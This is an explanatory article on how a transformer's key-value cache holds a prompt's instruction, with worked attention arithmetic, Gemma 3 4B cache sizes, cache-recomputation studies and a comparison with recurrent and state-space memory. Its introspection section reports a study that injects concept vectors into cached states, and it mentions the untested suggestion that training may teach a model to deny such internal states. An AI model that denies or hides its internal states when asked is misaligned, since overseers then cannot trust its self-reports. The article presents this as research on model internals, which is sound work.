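# What a transformer keeps of its prompt: the key-value cache and where a stated goal sits

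## How a transformer reads a prompt and generates text

A transformer is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls it the standard architecture for large language models. A user gives such a model a prompt, which may include instructions, questions and long documents. The model predicts the next small piece of text, the program running it adds that piece to the end of the sequence, and the model predicts again from the longer sequence. Between predictions, the program stores some of the vectors the model has computed for the prompt and the answer so far. This store is called the key-value cache, or KV cache. The prompt can affect the second and later pieces of the answer only through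 this cache and the wording of the answer so far.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and its position is its place in the sequence. Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google with about four billion parameters, has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, according to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025). For each token in the prompt, the model looks up an embedding, a vector of 2,560 numbers that it learned in training.

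That vector then goes through 34 layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write one layer out in full. With $h_p$ for the residual stream at position $p$, and leaving out the rescaling that precedes each part, it comes to

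$$\hat h_p = h_p + \text{Attention}(h_1,\dots,h_p), \qquad h_p^{\text{next}} = \hat h_p + \text{MLP}(\hat h_p).$$

A transformer has one residual stream per position, so a prompt of eleven tokens has eleven streams. Layers only add to a stream, so whatever one layer writes stays there until a later layer writes something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of a model do this cancelling.

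Attention is the only operation in the network that moves information between positions. The word "French" at position 3 can affect what the model predicts at position 11 only through attention. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The program uses these probabilities to pick the next token.

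### Attention, worked by hand

Inside a layer, the model multiplies each position's residual stream by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the position that is doing the reading. The keys and values belong to the positions it can read from. For a query $q$, with keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$ at the positions $j$ within its reach,

$$\text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

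The dot product $q\cdot k_j$ multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way. Each vector has $d$ components. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to one. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ keeps the scores in a workable range. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d$. Without the division, vectors of 256 numbers would therefore give scores with a typical magnitude of about 16. Softmax on scores that large puts nearly all the weight on one position and leaves almost no gradient for training.

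Here is the whole calculation for a new token at position 4, after three earlier tokens. Each vector has two components, and the numbers are invented. The new token's query is $q = (1, 2)$, and $\sqrt d = \sqrt 2 \approx 1.414$.

| Position | Key | Value | $q\cdot k$ | Divided by $\sqrt 2$ | $e$ to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 0.707 | 2.03 | 0.084 |
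| 2 | (2, −1) | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | (1, 3) | 4 | 2.828 | 16.92 | 0.703 |
| 4 (new) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 2 | 1.414 | 4.11 | 0.171 |

The exponentials add up to 24.06, and each weight is one exponential divided by that total. The first component of the output is 0.084 × 2 + 0.042 × 0 + 0.703 × 1 + 0.171 × (−1) = 0.70. The second is 0.084 × 0 + 0.042 × 2 + 0.703 × 3 + 0.171 × 1 = 2.36. The output is therefore (0.70, 2.36), which is mostly the third token's value. Position 2 scored zero but still got 4 percent of the weight because softmax gives every finite score some weight.

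Computing attention does not change the keys and values, and a different query would produce a different output from them. With $q = (2, -1)$, the same four keys produce weights of 0.105, 0.876, 0.006 and 0.013. The output becomes (0.20, 1.78), which now comes almost entirely from position 2, and the third token contributes almost nothing. A position's contribution to later computation therefore depends on the queries at later positions as well as on its own key and value.

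A real layer does this several times in parallel. Each copy is an attention head with its own learned matrices, and the layer combines the heads' outputs through one more matrix before adding them to the residual stream. Gemma 3 4B has 8 query heads per layer, each working with vectors of 256 numbers. Elhage and colleagues describe a head's basic work as reading information from one token's residual stream and writing it to another's.

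The formula alone does not account for word order. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a different pattern of sines and cosines to the embedding at each position. Gemma instead rotates every query and key, but not the values, by angles that depend on the token's position, so that the score between two tokens reflects how far apart they are.

The causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The model applies it by adding minus infinity to the score of every later position before the softmax. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, those positions get a weight of exactly zero, unlike position 2 in the table. The mask is needed because the model predicts every token of a text in parallel during training, and could otherwise copy each answer from the next position.

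### Prefill and decode

Consider the prompt "Answer in French. What is the capital of Peru?" Counting every word and punctuation mark as one token gives eleven positions. The instruction occupies positions 1 to 4 and the question positions 5 to 11. (A real chat prompt is somewhat longer. Gemma's format adds a token for the beginning of the text, markers around the user's turn and a marker that opens the model's turn, so the answer starts from the end of that last marker and not from the question mark.)

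Generation has two phases, which *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all eleven positions in parallel, one layer after another. In each layer it computes queries, keys and values for every position, and the program stores the keys and values in the cache. The causal mask still applies, so the model computes everything at "French" without any information about Peru, while the positions of the question can use the instruction from the first layer onwards. Deeper layers compute their keys and values from residual streams that attention has already added to, so the entry for "French" in layer 20 can reflect "Answer in" as well as the word itself.

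At the end of prefill, the model predicts the first token of the answer, say "La", from the residual stream at position 11. That stream has passed through all 34 layers, and in each layer its queries had access to the keys and values of positions 1 to 11.

Decode begins when the program feeds in that one token, at position 12. In layer 1, the model computes a query, a key and a value for the token. The program appends the key and value to that layer's cache, and the query attends to all twelve entries. Layers 2 to 34 repeat this process, each with its own cache, and the model then predicts "capitale". The model does not recompute positions 1 to 11, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from changing their keys and values.

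Suppose the answer continues "La capitale du Pérou est Lima, une ville côtière". Its tenth token, counting the comma, is "côtière", which the model predicts at position 20, where the newest token is "ville". In every layer, the query at position 20 can attend to twenty keys, eleven from the prompt and nine from the answer. Four of the prompt keys belong to "Answer in French." and are the same numbers that were available when the model predicted "La". The nine keys from the answer have been added since then, and someone guessing the next word from those French words alone would be unlikely to choose English.

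### What the cache saves

During decoding, the model never needs an old query. The output at position 20 depends on the query at position 20 and on the keys and values of positions 1 to 20. The model uses the query at position 7 only to compute the output at position 7. Real Python's *key-value cache (KV cache)* gives this as the reason that programs don't cache queries. In the code in *Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019), the function for one decoding step takes the previous keys and values, returns them with one new pair appended, and discards the query. In Gemma 3 4B, storing the queries as well would exactly double the size of the cache with no benefit.

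Without a cache, the model would have to process the entire sequence again for each new token, a redundancy that Raschka illustrates in *coding the kv cache in llms*. A ten-token answer to the Peru prompt takes 20 position computations with a cache, 11 in prefill and 9 in decode. Without one, the model would process 11 positions for the first token, 12 for the second and so on up to 20 for the tenth, 155 in all. For a thousand-token answer to a thousand-token prompt, the totals are 1,999 with a cache and about 1.5 million without. According to Hugging Face's *Caching*, the documentation of a widely used software library, the attention computation in a single step grows with the square of the sequence length if the model recomputes everything, and in proportion to the length if it uses the cache.

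Even with the cache, the work of generating each token grows in proportion to the length of the preceding text, because each new query is compared with every stored key. The hardware must also reload the cache from memory at each step, which Shazeer identified as the main limit on generation speed. In his translation model, reading the source sentence in parallel took 1.7 microseconds per token, while generating the output took 46. He then had all the heads in a layer share a single set of keys and values while keeping their separate queries. Generation time fell to 3.8 microseconds per token, and the model's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, fell only from 26.7 to 26.5 on the development set.

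Gemma 3 4B uses a milder version of the same idea. The page on the model in the Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* lists 8 query heads and 4 key-value heads, so two query heads share each set of keys and values. From that configuration follows the size of one token's entry:

$$34 \text{ layers} \times 4 \text{ key-value heads} \times 256 \text{ dimensions} \times 2 = 69{,}632 \text{ numbers},$$

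where the final 2 counts the key and the value. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number that makes 139,264 bytes, which is the figure of about 136 KB that Qasim and colleagues give. The token itself is one choice out of 262,000 and would fit in 18 bits, so the cache spends tens of thousands of times more space on a word than the word needs as text. The eleven tokens of the Peru prompt take up about 1.5 MB.

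The cache holds a token's full 136 KB only for a limited time. Only 5 of the 34 layers are global, meaning a position can attend to the whole sequence. The other 29 are sliding-window layers, which reach back no further than 1,024 tokens. Those layers no longer use a token's entry once it falls outside the window, and the sliding-window cache in Hugging Face's library removes old tokens as new ones come in. The 5 global layers keep their share, which is 10,240 numbers or 20 KB. The window makes no difference in a short exchange like the one about Peru, but in a conversation of several thousand tokens, an instruction at the very start remains directly readable in only 5 of the 34 layers.

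The Gemma Team chose this arrangement to save memory. In tests on a two-billion-parameter model with a context of 32,000 tokens, a cache with only global layers added 60 percent to the memory used by the model itself. Mixing global layers with layers limited to 1,024-token windows reduced this to less than 15 percent. Such savings matter because long contexts sharply reduce output. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the peak output of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on one graphics processor drops by a factor of 77 when the context grows from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. Even so, newer and larger models store more per token. Based on the layer and head counts in *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026), one token's entry in Gemma 4 31B takes about 880 KB in the standard cache, of which 80 KB belongs to global layers.

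When the model predicts "côtière", the entries for "Answer in French." are still in the cache and every head can attend to them, but the attention formula allows the weights on them to be close to zero. Does the model keep attending to those four positions as it writes, or does it stop after reading the instruction because later positions have already taken in the information they need?

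## What the cache keeps of a prompt

The entries for the four tokens of "Answer in French." stay in the cache until the program deletes them, whether or not the model keeps attending to them as it writes. Most of what we can say about their content follows from how attention is computed, and several papers from 2026 test the rest.

### Later text cannot change an entry

The keys and values for "Answer in French." are the same whether the next sentence asks about Peru or photosynthesis. To prove this, write $x_1, x_2, \dots$ for the tokens and $h_p^{(\ell)}$ for the residual stream at position $p$ after $\ell$ layers, so that $h_p^{(0)}$ is the embedding. We prove by induction on $\ell$ that $h_p^{(\ell)}$ depends only on the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_p$.

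Before the first layer, the residual stream at position $p$ doesn't depend on later tokens, because the model looks up the embedding from $x_p$ alone. Suppose the same is true at every position after $\ell$ layers. In the next layer, the query at position $p$ comes from $h_p^{(\ell)}$. The causal mask excludes later positions from the softmax, so they get a weight of exactly zero and don't affect the other weights. The attention output is therefore a function of $h_1^{(\ell)},\dots,h_p^{(\ell)}$, none of which depends on a token after $x_p$. The MLP works on position $p$ alone, so the claim also holds after $\ell+1$ layers and, by induction, through all 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B. The model computes each layer's key and value at position $p$ from the residual stream at that position and rotates the key by an amount that depends only on $p$, so neither the key nor the value depends on later tokens.

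Without the mask, adding a word at the end of a prompt would change the vectors at the beginning. This happens in the half of Vaswani and colleagues' translation model that reads the source sentence, where every position attends to every other.

Companies that run chatbots usually start every conversation with the same block of instructions, the system prompt. Nothing a user types after that block can alter its cache entries, so the program can compute them once and reuse them for everyone. For a 1,000-token system prompt, Gemma 3 4B would need one prefill and one stored copy of about 139 MB. This works only for text at the very beginning. If the company inserts the user's name before the instructions, every later token shifts by at least one position and has new text before it, so the program has to compute the whole block again.

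The same proof limits what an instruction's entries can contain. If the instruction "Answer in the language of the country in question" comes before a question about Peru, its entries can't contain anything about Spanish, and the model has to combine the instruction with the question at later positions. If the question comes first, the instruction's own entries can already reflect Peru.

The cached entries stay the same as a conversation grows, but softmax divides a total attention weight of one among more positions.

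### An entry depends on everything before it

In layer 1, "French" has the same value in "Answer in French" and "She teaches French", and the same key apart from the rotation for position. From layer 2 onwards, its keys and values differ between the two sentences because attention has already added information from the words before it.

This context matters in search-based question answering, where a system looks up passages that might contain the answer and puts them in the prompt before the question. The same passages often recur, so the system could compute a cache for each one in advance and join the caches when a question arrives. But the model would then compute the second passage's entries without having processed the first, and it would number the positions in each passage from zero.

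In *InfoFlow KV*, Teng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the damage and tested a repair. They joined separately cached passages and added the question. They then selected the 15 percent of passage tokens that received the most attention from the question's tokens, and recomputed only those tokens' keys and values, using the correct positions and the whole preceding text. The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are for Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on four sets of questions.

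| Question set | One prefill over everything | Passages cached separately | 15 percent recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMQA | 0.516 | 0.116 | 0.502 |
| MuSiQue | 0.372 | 0.101 | 0.339 |
| HotpotQA | 0.592 | 0.306 | 0.595 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.165 | 0.208 | 0.229 |

The unrepaired cache does badly on the first three sets, which require the model to combine facts from different passages. The drop is smaller in the other two models tested. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, falls from 0.459 to 0.307 on 2WikiMQA and recovers to 0.421 with repair. Caching parts of an image separately had a similar effect. A vision model's score on questions about charts fell from 83 to 71 when each picture was split into two separately cached pieces, and to 62 with four.

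On NarrativeQA, by contrast, the separately cached passages beat the full prefill in both Qwen and Llama, so missing context doesn't always hurt. The joined caches also have wrong positions, so the comparison can't show how much of the loss on the other three sets comes from missing context. It does show that a cached passage can't be reused anywhere as if it were plain text. Repairing 15 percent of the tokens recovers nearly all of the loss in Qwen, so for most tokens in these passages, entries computed in isolation seem to have been good enough.

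### Rebuilding the cache from the text

If every entry depends only on the tokens up to its position, a program can throw the cache away and compute it again. Qasim and colleagues set out to show that nothing is lost by doing so. Their starting point is how a layer makes its keys and values. With $\bar h_p$ for the rescaled residual stream that enters the layer, $W_K$ and $W_V$ for the layer's learned matrices and $R_p$ for the rotation at position $p$,

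$$k_p = R_p\,W_K\,\bar h_p, \qquad v_p = W_V\,\bar h_p.$$

Anyone who has the residual stream entering a layer can therefore compute that layer's cache. Both were recorded during runs of six models, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and the recomputed entries were compared with the cached ones. They matched exactly in the five models where every layer attends to the whole sequence, and in the 5 global layers of the sixth, Gemma 3 4B. In Gemma's 29 sliding-window layers, the values matched but the keys didn't, because the rotation there depended on the token's place within the window.

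Identical arithmetic on identical inputs gives identical results, so this test mainly checked the software. In a more practical test, each model wrote 30 tokens in reply to a request to explain why the sky is blue, once with a cache and once without, always taking the most probable token. Each of the six models produced the same 30 tokens both times, and the runs without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. This test used only one short prompt, but the five models without sliding windows also gave the same predictions with and without a cache on 500 multiple-choice questions.

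They then make a stronger claim, that a single residual vector per token is enough for all the layers. On Gemma 3 4B, that would mean storing 5 KB per token instead of 136 KB. They say recovering a layer's keys and values takes little more than one matrix multiplication per token.

A program can't compute the keys at every layer directly from one saved residual stream vector per position. The formula for $k_p$ needs the vector that enters that particular layer, and this vector changes from layer to layer. To get from the vector entering layer 1 to the one entering layer 20, the program has to run layers 1 through 19, and the attention in each of them also needs the vectors at all the earlier positions. The saved vector would have to come from the bottom of the network to serve every layer, since the layers don't run backwards. But the vector there is just the token's embedding, which the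 program could look up from the token without saving it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the version that works in *AnchorKV*. They save the residual streams at a few chosen layers for every token so far, and rebuild the rest by running the original layers forward over the whole text. Across nine models, the rebuilt caches were exact in all 36 control runs. As a negative control, they used a saved vector directly for other layers, without running the layers in between, and this produced errors in all 34 runs to which the test applied. To handle the sliding-window keys, they store each token's position number alongside its vector, which takes four bytes per token.

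With only one saved vector per token, rebuilding the cache takes nearly as much work as reading the prompt again. For a prompt of 32,768 tokens in Gemma 3 4B, prefill took 18.7 seconds and the rebuild took 17.0. Saving a vector at every layer avoids the extra work but takes 170 KB per token, more than the cache it replaces. Li and colleagues don't present this as a correction, and they describe the one-vector scheme as one end of their range of options. Three of the four also worked on the earlier paper, so this isn't an independent check, but the negative control leaves little doubt about the point.

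In exact arithmetic, the text and the model's weights determine the cache completely, but on real hardware a rebuilt cache may differ slightly from the old one. The two match bit for bit only if the program processes the text in the same pieces as before. When they ran the same text in two pieces instead of one, the different order of rounding moved some of the model's output scores by up to 1.25. An increase of that size in one token's score multiplies its odds by about 3.5.

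### Is the cache only a shortcut?

Qasim and colleagues conclude that the cache is "a computational shortcut, not an information store". One could go further and argue that if a program can delete the cache before every token and still get the same answer, the cache can't be the model's memory of anything. On this view, the model starts afresh at each token and only the text carries over.

Without a cache, the program discards the keys and values after generating each token. To generate "côtière", the model therefore computes the keys and values for "Answer in French." again in every layer, and the query at position 20 attends to them. Apart from rounding, the numbers at positions 1 to 4 are the same as the ones a cache would have held. The instruction stays available because each new token attends over the whole sequence, and the cache is one way of implementing that. To cut the model off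 from its earlier states, a program would have to restrict the attention, which would change the output.

As the objection says, an ordinary cache contains no information beyond the text and the weights, but it still gives later tokens more to work with than the words alone. The layer-20 entry for "French" is the product of 19 layers of processing, and a query in layer 20 can read the result directly. A page of worked sums is useful in the same way, though it adds no information to the list of problems.

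However, the model does lose some of its internal state between tokens, as Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*. A later token can read an entry from layer 20 only in its own layer 20, so what it reads passes to the layers above and can't return to layer 1 for more processing. The last layer's output doesn't enter the cache. The program uses it to pick a token, and only that token is fed back into the first layer. In Gemma 3 4B, this reduces a vector of 2,560 numbers to about 18 bits.

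Wang and colleagues changed this. In their design the model combines the last layer's output at one position with the embedding of the token that the program picked, and takes the result as its next input:

$$u_t = W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e_t).$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of the new token, $h_{t-1}$ is the final state at the previous position, and $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices. The function $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors component by component, so the token adjusts the strength of each component of the previous state. One of the billion-parameter models trained this way, after instruction tuning, solved 70.7 percent of a set of school mathematics problems with the feedback on and 68.1 percent with it off.

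For such a model, the text of a conversation is no longer enough to rebuild the cache by ordinary prefill. Prefill processes all the tokens in parallel, but each generated token's input includes the final state at the previous position, which hasn't been computed yet. The program can rebuild the cache by processing the answer one token at a time, as it did when generating it. It can also approximate the cache with several parallel passes, each using the final states from the pass before. On four answers to mathematics problems, averaging 420 tokens, three passes gave keys and values within about 1.2 percent of the originals, and the most probable next token matched at 99.88 percent of positions. A pass that used the true recorded states was still off by about 1 percent because of rounding.

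Even in this design, the tokens and weights determine the cache, because replaying the text token by token rebuilds it. But the design shows that easy recomputation is a feature of the standard transformer, and that a one-line change to the decoding loop can remove it. The objection seemed plausible largely because prefill makes the cache so easy to rebuild.

### Adding something that the text doesn't contain

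In ordinary use, it is hard to tell whether a later token is using the earlier text or the internal states the model computed from it, because the text determines the states. To separate the two, an experiment has to change the states and leave the text the same.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters and 64 layers. They began with a vector for each of nine concepts: cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music. To make the vector for cats, they compared the model's internal states on prompts such as "Please talk about cats." and "Please talk about anything." and took the main direction of difference. Adding this vector to the residual stream while the model writes makes it talk about cats.

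In the experiment, the researchers add a concept vector to layers 21 to 42 while the model processes the first user message and a fixed reply, and they store the resulting keys and values. They then stop adding the vector and append a second user message, which asks whether the model detects an injected thought, followed by the opening words of a reply, "The answer is". Finally, they measure the probability that the next token is "yes".

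The model wrote none of this text, and the words are the same with and without the injection. No vector is active when the model processes the question. Any difference in the answer must therefore have come through the keys and values of the first turn.

When the prompt gave only a plain description of the procedure, the probability of "yes" was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. The researchers then added to the first message a document that explained how the cache carries information forward and quoted the abstract of earlier work. The probability rose to 0.8 percent without an injection and 39.9 percent with one. Under the same description of the procedure, filler text as long as the document had only a minor effect.

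The wording of the question affected accuracy in ways that nobody has explained. With a vaguer question, about whether some concept seems "particularly salient", accuracy in telling the two cases apart was 68 to 84 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best result came with the meaningless filler text. For Llama-3.3-70B the pattern reversed, and accuracy fell from 75 percent without the explanatory document to 38 percent with it.

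The injection may simply disturb the model and make it say "yes" more often. The researchers tested this with questions unrelated to injected thoughts, but the results don't fully rule it out. The probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points on plain factual questions, by up to 8 points on matters of taste, such as pineapple on pizza, and by up to 26 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under some of the prompts, the shift on questions people often get wrong was larger than the shift on the question about injection. Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors had almost no effect.

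A second test deals with that worry better. The researchers gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts, shuffled between trials, and asked which one was present. They read the answer from the intermediate layers, using the model's own final step for turning a residual stream into token scores. Under the best prompt, the answer read from layer 62 was correct in 99.9 percent of the trials where "programming" was injected, 89 percent for "death" and 86 percent for "truth". It was never correct for cats or bread. Over all nine concepts, the answers carried 1.66 bits of information about which concept was injected, out of a possible 3.17, which a general disturbance couldn't produce.

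The signal shows up from about layer 48, well above the layers that received the vector. It peaks around layers 58 to 62 and falls sharply in the last two or three layers, so much of it is lost before the output. The researchers suggest that training may have taught the model to deny such things, but they didn't test this.

Researchers dispute whether any of this counts as introspection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, who found that models can't reliably tell a change to their internal states from a matching change to the input text. They also cite Lederman and Mahowald (2026), who argue that picking the concept from a list shows only that the vector's effects persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. What the cache keeps depends only on persistence, which the critics accept. Information that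 appeared nowhere in the text entered the cached entries, stayed there after its source was gone, and affected a later answer.

In a post about an earlier version of the work, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues conclude that transformers are "stateful within a conversation", and call it a common misconception that no state persists between tokens. They add that a provider can discard the cache and recompute it without making any difference to the model, which is true of an ordinary conversation but not of their own experiment. If the program had rebuilt the first turn's cache from the words, the injected concept would have vanished, and the answers would have gone back to what they were without an injection. The experiment is a rare case of a cache that holds more than its text, and it required deliberate tampering. In normal use, the cache entries for "Answer in French." contain only what the model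 computed from those words and any text before them.

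## What counts as discarding an input

After a transformer with an ordinary cache processes the instruction "Answer in French.", the entries for those four tokens stay in the cache. Some other neural networks keep only the result of processing their input. But someone who claims that a model has discarded an instruction could mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

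| Sense of "discarded" | What it would mean for "Answer in French." | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Erased from memory | The program has deleted the four entries | Look at what the program stores |
| Stored but unreachable | The information still exists, but later queries have no way to get at it | Trace what each layer can attend to, and test recall |
| Reachable but not read | Later queries could attend to the entries but give them almost no weight | Measure the attention weights |
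| Read but not needed | Later queries do give them weight, but the answer would be the same without them | Remove the entries and compare the answers |

When Gemma 3 4B predicts "côtière" at position 20, the program hasn't erased the instruction, and all 34 layers can reach it because it lies well within the 1,024-token window. The layers can read it to different degrees, since every available position gets some weight, and even a large weight adds little if the value is close to zero. The model might also read the instruction without needing it, because nine tokens of French could be enough to keep the answer in French. Only an experiment that deletes the instruction's cache entries or blocks attention to them can show whether the model needs it.

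An erased entry is also unreachable, and no query can read an unreachable entry. None of this determines whether the model still needs the entry. A program can erase the entries for an instruction to answer in French while the model still needs them, and the answer may then drift into English. All four senses concern the instruction's own entries. Later positions may have taken up the information in them, so a model can lose those entries and still follow the instruction.

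### A sentence in one vector

The juicer picture fits the first neural translation systems almost exactly. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used two recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a fixed set of numbers, its state, which it updates after every word. The first network read an English sentence. Its final state became the starting state of the second network, which wrote the French translation. With $v$ for that state, $x$ for the English words and $y$ for the French ones,

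$$p(y_1,\dots,y_{T'}\mid x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T'} p(y_t\mid v,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The English words don't appear on the right-hand side. They could affect the translation only through $v$, which had 8,000 numbers whether the sentence had five words or fifty. The second network then updated even that state as it wrote, so the English sentence was erased, in the table's terms.

Five such networks together reached a BLEU score of 34.8, compared with 33.3 for a conventional system that translated phrase by phrase, and they had no trouble with long sentences. Feeding in the English backwards raised the score from 25.9 to 30.6. Sutskever and colleagues think this made training easier because it brought the first English words close to the first French ones.

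Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the single vector was a bottleneck. Their fixed-vector network, with 1,000 units, translated much worse as sentences grew longer. In one test sentence, a doctor may admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The network translated the first half correctly but ended with "en fonction de son état de santé" ("depending on his state of health").

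"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" introduced attention so that a translation network would not have to compress the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector. The network keeps a vector for every source word and computes a new weighted sum of these vectors for each word it writes. The transformer later did much the same, but with a dot product instead of a small network to compute the scores. After training on sentences of up to 50 words, the network with attention had a BLEU score of 26.8, against 17.8 for the fixed-vector network, and it showed no decline on sentences of 50 words or more. Even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, it beat the fixed-vector network trained on sentences of up to 50.

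The comparison doesn't prove that one vector is too small for a sentence. On the same test set, the best single network from Sutskever and colleagues scored 30.6 without attention, while the attention network reached 28.5 after extra training. The network without attention had four layers and a much larger vocabulary, so this comparison isn't fair either. The lasting change from attention was that memory grew with the text, so a longer sentence no longer had to fit into the same space.

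### Counting states

Recurrent networks are still used, and a newer family called state-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, also keeps a state of fixed size. These models are appealing because neither their memory nor their work per token grows with the length of the text. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) treats them all as one class. Such a model has a state $S_i$ after $i$ tokens, a rule $S_i=u(S_{i-1},x_i)$ that updates it, and a function that turns the state into the next output token.

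A state of $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ values. If two prompts leave the model in the same state, it will continue both in the same way, so it can tell at most $2^b$ prompts apart. With a vocabulary of $D$ tokens there are $D^L$ prompts of length $L$. To keep them all distinct, the model needs

$$2^b\ge D^L,\qquad\text{or}\qquad L\le\frac{b}{\log_2 D}.$$

One megabyte, counted as $2^{20}$ bytes, is 8,388,608 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes $\log_2 128{,}000\approx 16.97$ bits, so a one-megabyte state can hold at most about 494,000 arbitrary tokens. A model with a state of $b$ bits that has to repeat a random prompt of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $D$ can succeed on at most $2^b$ of the $D^L$ possible prompts. Every token beyond the limit therefore divides its best possible success rate by 128,000.

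The limit is for arbitrary text. Ordinary English is predictable, so a clever encoding could fit more of it into the same space. Even without compression, 494,000 tokens would cover three or four novels. The same arithmetic applies to a transformer's cache, but the cache grows with the prompt and is far from the limit.

### Why real models fail much earlier

Fixed-state models lose text at prompt lengths far below the limit given by the counting argument. Below that limit, the argument shows only that there are enough different states to tell prompts apart. The model still has to learn to write the prompt into its state and read any chosen part back out.

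The usual method of storage makes the second task hard. *The Key Handoff* (2026) describes the memory of a Mamba-2 layer as a decayed sum of outer products. In its general form, each token adds one matrix, built from its value and key, to what is already there:

$$M_t=\gamma_t M_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top},\qquad \text{output}=M_t\,q.$$

The factor $\gamma_t$ shrinks the older content. Without this shrinking, the output would be the sum of all stored values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with the query. A query that matches one key retrieves exactly that key's value only if the other keys are perpendicular to that key.

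Suppose the keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The query (0.6, 0.8) returns $v_3+0.6v_1+0.8v_2$, and no query returns any of the three values alone, because the matrix has only two columns. With 128 components per key, at most 128 keys can be perpendicular to one another. Attention stores each key separately, so softmax can bring the weights of the wrong keys close to zero.

A model can store the right words but be unable to retrieve the one it needs. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) tests a one-layer Mamba model by giving it a list of key-value pairs and then asking for the values by key. The complete model gets every answer right. Without its small convolution, which mixes each token with the ones just before it, accuracy drops to about 6 percent, roughly what picking at random from the list's sixteen values would give. The model apparently still stores the values but has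 lost their links to the keys, so it can't retrieve the right one by key.

Training matters as well. In *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022) tested whether models can recall exact words. In their texts, Mary writes down a list of nouns before a meeting, takes a break, and then reads the list again. They measured the model's surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each noun) on the second list as a percentage of its surprisal on the first. Perfect recall would give close to 0 percent, and no recall about 100 percent. For comparison, some texts repeated the nouns in a different order or used new ones. The figures below are medians over 230 lists of ten unrelated nouns.

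| Model | Same list | Same nouns, new order | New nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained on about 8 million web documents | 2% | 58% | 96% |
| Transformer of the same depth, trained on Wikipedia articles | 88% | 92% | 99% |

GPT-2 did about as well with 435 tokens between the lists as with 26. The experiments also included a recurrent network with more parameters than the second transformer. It had trained on the same Wikipedia articles and predicted ordinary text about as well. Its surprisal fell by only about 5 percent, and only if the nouns belonged to one category, such as birds. The order of the nouns made no difference. The network had kept rough information about what kind of words were on the list.

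GPT-2's 2 percent overstates what attention alone achieves, because GPT-2 was also trained on far more text. With equal training text, the Wikipedia transformer's surprisal on unrelated nouns fell by 12 percent, while the recurrent network's barely fell. That transformer had the whole first list in its cache and could attend to every word, but it made little use of the list. GPT-2 still needed attention to succeed. When the researchers scrambled the matrices that produce its queries and keys, its figure on lists of related nouns rose from 3 to 90 percent.

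Jelassi and colleagues set a harder task, copying a whole text. They trained models of about 160 million parameters from scratch on random strings of up to 300 letters, and the transformers needed a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model. When they trained models on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on longer ones, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters, while a transformer with a suitable position encoding stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000.

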